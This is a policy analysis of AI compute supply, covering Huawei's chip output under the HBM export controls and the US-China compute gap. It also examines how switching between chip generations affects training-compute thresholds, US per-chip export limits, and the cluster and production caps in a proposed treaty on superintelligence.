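| Estimate | Result | Assumption about substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, domestic HBM only | 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026 | Almost none: nothing replaces foreign HBM except CXMT's output |
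| Patel and colleagues, enough HBM | Over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 | Full: every SMIC die gets memory |
| Epoch AI, all sources | 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, under 4% of Nvidia's output | Partial: slower memory, stockpile and smuggling fill part of the gap |
| Epoch AI, domestic HBM only | About 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 | Almost none, with HBM as the limit throughout |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, or 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's compute | Full in effect: output doubles each year with no check on memory |

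McGuire deliberately chose chip counts that favor Huawei, which strengthens his conclusion because Huawei still falls behind. Those counts would be misleading as a forecast. Epoch AI notes that its own figures through 2028 would be upper limits if logic or packaging ran short before HBM.

IFP put the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, assuming no exports or smuggling. The range depends on whether Blackwell's speed is measured in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. Counting chips treats an old one as a full substitute for a new one, and CSIS says the gap in compute is larger.

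ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's installed stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If the United States has three quarters of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, its lead is about five times. ChinaTalk reached the same number from supply and from demand, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the demand estimate depends on an assumed utilization rate. It divides about 558,000 H100-equivalents in use by an assumed 20% utilization across the whole fleet. At 40% the stock would be 1.4 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

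### How much the HBM controls cut

Estimating the effect of the HBM controls also requires an estimate of how many Ascends Huawei would have made without them. The next table calculates this from three of the wafer estimates, assuming 12 910Cs per wafer and a packaging yield of 80%. It compares the results with two estimates of what Huawei can make under the controls in 2026, which are Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents and about 240,000 under Patel and colleagues' assumption that Huawei has only domestic HBM.

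| Wafers a month for Ascends | Output with unlimited HBM (million H100-equivalents) | Cut if Huawei finds substitutes | Cut with domestic HBM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.6 | None | 63% |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 52% | 87% |
| 45,000 | 4.1 | 78% | 94% |

The estimated cut to Huawei's 2026 output from the HBM controls ranges from nothing to 94% across the rows. The bottom row reproduces Patel and colleagues' figure of more than 5 million chips, but it assumes that Huawei gets all of SMIC's advanced capacity. The top row probably understates the effect. Huawei had little reason to order dies that it couldn't pair with memory, so the memory shortage may already have lowered the 7,000-wafer figure. The middle row seems the most reasonable, and it suggests that the controls cut output by roughly half.

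This covers only the controls on memory. Controls on lithography machines and on TSMC also reduce the number and quality of Chinese dies, and controls on finished chips probably matter more than either. By January, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, which have over twice the compute that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year. Even the export rule's cap of up to about 1 million chips could provide slightly more compute than Huawei's output. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would shrink the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

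Over a longer period, China can replace more of what it lacks, though its chips may then become the larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028, it expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in compute per gigabyte to grow to nine times. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users. With domestic HBM alone, it would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 measured by bandwidth, compared with 1% measured by 8-bit compute.

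Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese companies run 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, more than ten times its domestic output in 2028 but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. SMIC would have to supply dies for all of that memory, so the result for 2030 could depend on the wafer estimates, which matter little in 2026.

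## What does fungibility mean for compute thresholds and caps on chips?

Governments and treaty drafters use computing power in three kinds of rule, and chipmakers' ability to switch products affects each differently. The EU, California and New York set thresholds on the total computation used to train a model. US export rules limit the speed of a single chip. Treaty proposals would cap the size of chip clusters, the stock of chips or their yearly production. A switch from Blackwell to Rubin barely affects a training threshold. Per-chip limits give designers a reason to sell more chips just below the limit, and switching products can make a production cap that counts chips completely ineffective.

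### Thresholds on training runs

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives this figure in its text of 27 July 2026. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which revised New York's RAISE Act, uses the same number. Enforcement there starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. None of these thresholds bans training, but crossing one brings duties such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents.

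The time a developer needs to reach a threshold is:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

An H100 is rated at about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 35% utilisation, meaning it achieves 35% of that speed, it completes about 3 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 3.3 million chip-days, or 33,000 H100s running for 100 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes a tenth as many chip-days.

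| Chip | Chip-days for 10^26 operations (16-bit) | Chips for a 100-day run (16-bit) | Chips for a 100-day run (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.3 million | 33,000 | 16,500 |
| B300 | 1.3 million | 13,200 | 6,600 |
| Rubin | 0.8 million | 8,300 | 1,900 |

The 8-bit column matters because the state laws' definitions don't specify a bit length, so a short multiplication counts as much as a long one. The 8-bit column is probably also the better guide for the B300, which reached about a third of its rated 8-bit speed in Nvidia's June 2026 training results. Rubin may not reach 35% in its first year.

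A training run takes the same number of operations on 33,000 H100s as on 8,300 Rubins, so nobody can avoid a training threshold by changing chips. But better chips can make the threshold cheaper to cross. At SemiAnalysis' ownership costs of $3.57 an hour for a Rubin and about $2.20 for a B300, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million on either chip in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, it costs about $35 million on B300s and $16 million on Rubins. As Rubin spreads, more developers will come under the rules, including some whose models are far from the frontier.

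The EU text requires the European Commission to amend its compute threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. It can't make the changes itself, and legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who the bill covers, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. California and New York both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that crosses the compute threshold cheaply has fewer duties.

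Developers can also replace training operations with other computing. The EU Act's recitals, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them, count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. New York counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. It's therefore unclear whether New York would count the compute a developer uses to have one model write training text for another, which could be a large amount. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, raises a similar problem. The Commission's guidelines address this by counting the large model's compute as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

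### Limits on the speed of each chip

US export rules use both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimetres. The table lists the thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

| TPP | Performance density | Where exports needed a licence in February 2025 |
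|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Worldwide |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Worldwide |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | China and other listed countries |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | China and other listed countries |

Nvidia's H20 shows how closely a designer can stay below these thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. With a Hopper die of 814 mm², its performance density is about 2.9, also below the threshold of 3.2. The government therefore had to restrict the chip separately in April 2025.

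A million H100-equivalents would take about 190,000 N5 wafers as H20s, compared with 29,000 as H100s, because each H20 uses a full-size Hopper die. When wafers are scarce, this inefficiency makes the limit more effective, because Nvidia would usually rather use them for chips that sell for more. When a foundry has idle lines, the main obstacle is cost.

The density test is meant to block a cheaper way around the TPP limit of 4,800, which is to use several smaller chips. An H100's density is about 19.5, so at the same density Nvidia could make a 246 mm² chip with a TPP just under the limit. Three or four of these would match an H100 with about the same amount of silicon. The density test lowers the limit to 1,600 for chips this dense, which allows a die of about 82 mm². Ten of those would still match an H100 with about the same amount of silicon, and small dies have better yields. But the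 buyer would have to pay for extra packages, memory and networking, and the resulting system would serve large models badly. The rules exempt chips that aren't meant for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly changed its tests. In October 2023 it replaced the original criteria with two simpler paragraphs (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The January 2026 rule for the H200 and similar chips adds a limit on memory bandwidth and covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Without the on-sale requirement, Nvidia could design a half-size Blackwell for China, because a single B300 die has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,000, below the rule's limit of 21,000.

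Another problem is that a foundry may not know how fast the finished chip will be when it makes the dies. TSMC may not have known this when it made dies that ended up with Huawei. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that a die made at 16/14 nm or below is for a restricted data-centre chip. An approved designer can rebut this presumption by attesting to the chip's speed. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packager can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but only for packages without HBM. BIS uses process node, transistor count and the presence of HBM here because a factory can check them more easily than the chip's performance.

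Limits on each chip don't limit the total compute a country can buy, but licences can. Applicants have to state the combined TPP of what they want to export, and BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the amount in the purchase order, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. The H200 rule also caps total shipments to China.

### Caps on clusters and production

Treaty proposals would limit compute directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft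 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI was still proposing the plan in May 2026 (*Summary*, 2026), though the drafters accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Developers would need approval for any run above 10^22. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would follow new chips from the fab to the data centre, and the United States and China could agree to limit annual chip production.

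The cluster limit still works when chip generations change because it is measured in compute. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440, which allows six B300s or one Rubin. The draft also defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and by that measure the limit allows three Rubins. The two definitions agree for the H100 but differ by a factor of about 2.2 for Rubin, so a treaty would have to choose one or apply whichever is stricter. Scher and colleagues already use a similar rule for training runs, counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by using lower-precision numbers.

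The limit's size is based on training time. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore train a small model without permission, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

New chips do make monitoring harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly from their size and power use. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 14 megawatts. With Rubins, the same rated 8-bit compute takes about 1,100 chips and 3–4 megawatts, so the site would be much easier to hide.

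Production caps depend most on the unit they are counted in, and the draft doesn't specify one. Suppose governments cap 2027 output at 17.7 million chips, the number that the packaging lines in the earlier projection could produce if they made only B300s. Those chips would provide 44 million H100-equivalents of compute. If the lines could switch freely to Rubin, they would produce 13.3 million chips, which would provide about 117 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers would be a quarter below the cap while producing 2.6 times as much compute.

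The draft's other articles would prevent some of this. Parties would ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so chipmakers could switch only to existing designs, but those include Rubin, which is already shipping in volume. The production limits are also meant to allow replacements, which raise the same problem. Replacing a million worn-out H100s with a million Rubins multiplies their compute by 8.75 in 8-bit arithmetic or by four in 16-bit.

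A cap on chips in H100-equivalents resembles the naval treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent and which limited warships by displacement, not just by number. But no single measure of compute is as stable as a ship's tonnage. A cap of 50 million H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic would allow 20 million B300s or 5.7 million Rubins, and the B300s would have more than twice as much 16-bit compute in total as the Rubins. Designers would also add whatever the cap doesn't count, such as the extra memory that distinguishes the B300 from the B200. A production cap should therefore limit 8-bit speed, 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth separately.

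### Capping memory, packaging or wafers instead

Governments could instead cap an input to chip production, since few companies make each one. The best input to cap would have few other uses, be hard for chip designers to avoid, and yield about the same compute in any chip. No input does well on all three.

| Input | Share used by the four big AI designers in 2025 | Rise in compute per unit from B300 to Rubin (8-bit, 16-bit) | Main ways around a cap |
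|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (N5 and N3) | About 11% | 3.5 times, 1.6 times | Wafers declared for phones or PCs |
| CoWoS wafers | About 87% | 2.6 times, 1.2 times | Other packaging methods, chips without an interposer |
| HBM | About 90% by value | 3.5 times, 1.6 times | Shorter stacks, slower memory, memory on the processor |

A cap on all logic wafers would mostly restrict phones and PCs, so inspectors would have to distinguish AI wafers from the rest. They could do this inside a monitored fab because accelerator dies are large and distinctive. A cap on HBM would affect few other products, but Huawei's 950PR and Nvidia's Rubin CPX show that designers can already build useful accelerators without it. A packaging cap would weaken least when the chip generation changes, but it would also miss Rubin CPX.

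To be safe, regulators would have to set an input cap on the assumption that factories make the best existing chip. To limit production to 50 million H100-equivalents a year, they could allow about 510,000 CoWoS wafers, which would reach that limit if they were all used for Rubins. The same wafers would yield only 19 million H100-equivalents if they were used for B300s. The cap would either prevent owners of older lines from making much of the compute they could have made, or push them to convert faster.

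Inputs work better as a check on declared production. If inspectors know how much HBM the three big makers shipped, they can compare it with the memory in declared chips. But the accounting would have to be very accurate. The earlier estimates imply about 4.4 billion gigabytes of HBM in 2026. One per cent of that is enough for about 150,000 Rubins, which could complete 10^26 operations in less than a week. Ordinary production losses are larger. At a packaging yield of 93%, about 7% of the memory ends up in failed packages, and a cheating company could report working chips as scrap. Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Inspectors would have to treat failed packages and loose memory stacks the same way.

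Their list of things to monitor is therefore sensible. It starts with HBM, logic dies, packaging, testing, server assembly and key inputs such as EUV machines. A company that wanted to hide chips would have to falsify several records that independent suppliers also keep. Monitoring would be weakest in China, whose domestic supply chain doesn't depend on EUV machines or foreign memory makers.

### Warning time if a state leaves

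In arms control, breakout time is how long a state needs to build a banned weapon after deciding to do so. For AI, it is the time between starting a banned project and completing it, and other states need to detect the project and respond within that time. The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal.

Slow factory conversion helps caps on chips work, because a state with only phone-chip and ordinary memory lines can't turn them into a large supply of accelerators within a year. Converting a logic line takes several quarters, qualifying a new HBM product can take more than a year, and new fabs take longer still.

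But this protection is weaker if the state already makes AI chips. It has the designs and masks, so it can immediately switch from phone wafers to accelerator wafers, and finished chips follow about four months after the wafers leave the fab. A production cap doesn't prevent this if the factories keep their tools. If packaging lines with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month had to stay within the 510,000-wafer annual cap above, more than half of that capacity would be idle. Restarting it could add over 5 million H100-equivalents a month if there were enough dies and memory. The draft limits annual output because of the build-up of excess capacity, but output limits alone leave that capacity in place. A treaty concerned with warning time should also limit installed packaging tools and the tools that add HBM's vertical connections.

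Existing chips matter more than factories because a state can use them immediately. China's stock, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, would leave little time. The table assumes 35% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic.

| H100-equivalents that the state keeps | Share of the estimated stock | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 100% | 1.2 days | 12 days |
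| 280,000 | 10% | 12 days | 4 months |
| 28,000 | 1% | 4 months | 3.2 years |

The time in the first row is too short in practice, because many of the chips are at separate sites and can't easily work on one run. Even so, a state that kept a tenth of its chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in weeks, long before any new factory could make a difference. The United States, with perhaps three quarters of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents, could do it faster.

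Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips as well as tracking new ones. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, in reply to the objection that fast-growing production will soon make today's chips a small share of the total. The projection for 2027 supports both sides. At announced conversion rates, the world would add 105 million H100-equivalents that year, so if monitoring began now, most of the stock at the end of the year would be new and traceable. But starting a year later would triple the number of chips inspectors would have to find.

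A production cap would also take years to shrink the existing stock of chips. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to last only a few years, but H100s from 2023 already have rental contracts through 2028. If production stopped today, much of that stock would probably still work in the early 2030s.

The draft therefore requires a departing state to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, during the notice period. A state that leaves because it wants superintelligence is unlikely to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger alternatives, such as kill switches that either power could trigger in the other's clusters, or chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries. These act directly on the stock of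 chips, so they would give more warning time than any limit on factories. But new chips with such locks would take years to develop and deploy, and existing chips would need retrofits.

Destroying the chips and decommissioning the supply chain would give the longest warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer monitoring because it preserves the benefits of existing AI and they expect to be able to track chips and verify how owners use them.

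### Algorithms, inference and distributed training

Critics of compute thresholds argue that other changes will undermine them even if factories never switch products. The largest is algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a 16-H100 cluster limit would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps, such as the 7.2-fold saving that the same research attributes to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

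Chip fungibility is a smaller problem than algorithmic progress. Moving all production from B300s to Rubins multiplies 8-bit compute per chip by 3.5, which equals about 14 months of algorithmic progress at the historical rate. The gain in 16-bit compute equals about five months. The hardware gain also happens once per generation, and regulators can see it on a specification sheet.

A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its compute thresholds thinks superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 operations, which one H100 could do in about 27 hours at full speed. If so, no rule about chips could prevent it. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

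Scher and colleagues' main reply is to restrict research as well as compute. Their draft treaty bans work that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and it would let developers use only approved methods in runs above 10^22 operations. Inspectors would test models from these runs for unexpected gains, and the treaty body could immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days while governments considered a permanent change. A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues believe it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but a small group with ordinary computers could escape notice.

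The EU needs such measures less because it uses its threshold only to select models for closer attention. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if it has equivalent capabilities. As algorithms improve, more capable models will fall below the threshold, and the Commission would have to find them case by case.

Inference is harder for all of these rules to cover. A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each question, and those operations don't count toward a training threshold. Scher and colleagues concede that this shift could weaken their plan, and that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models weren't clearly capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is weaker after more than a year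 of rapid progress.

One proposal is to separate inference from training partly by restricting the links between chips, since training needs much more bandwidth. Restricting the links inside a rack would slow inference, because the serving benchmarks showed how much Blackwells gain from them. Limiting only the traffic between racks would do less harm. But reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less reliable, because the model generates attempts at tasks during training, and this looks much like serving users.

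Distributed training poses the opposite problem, because it uses many clusters that are each too small to monitor. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could complete 10^24 operations in about a week at perfect efficiency, or in ten weeks at 10% efficiency. They would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The draft forbids owners to network such clusters for banned runs, and it treats machines as one cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits a second. That is about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for each chip in a Blackwell rack. Slow links make it hard to train a large model this way, so the rule's strength depends on whether researchers find methods that need much less communication. The draft also bans research into those methods.
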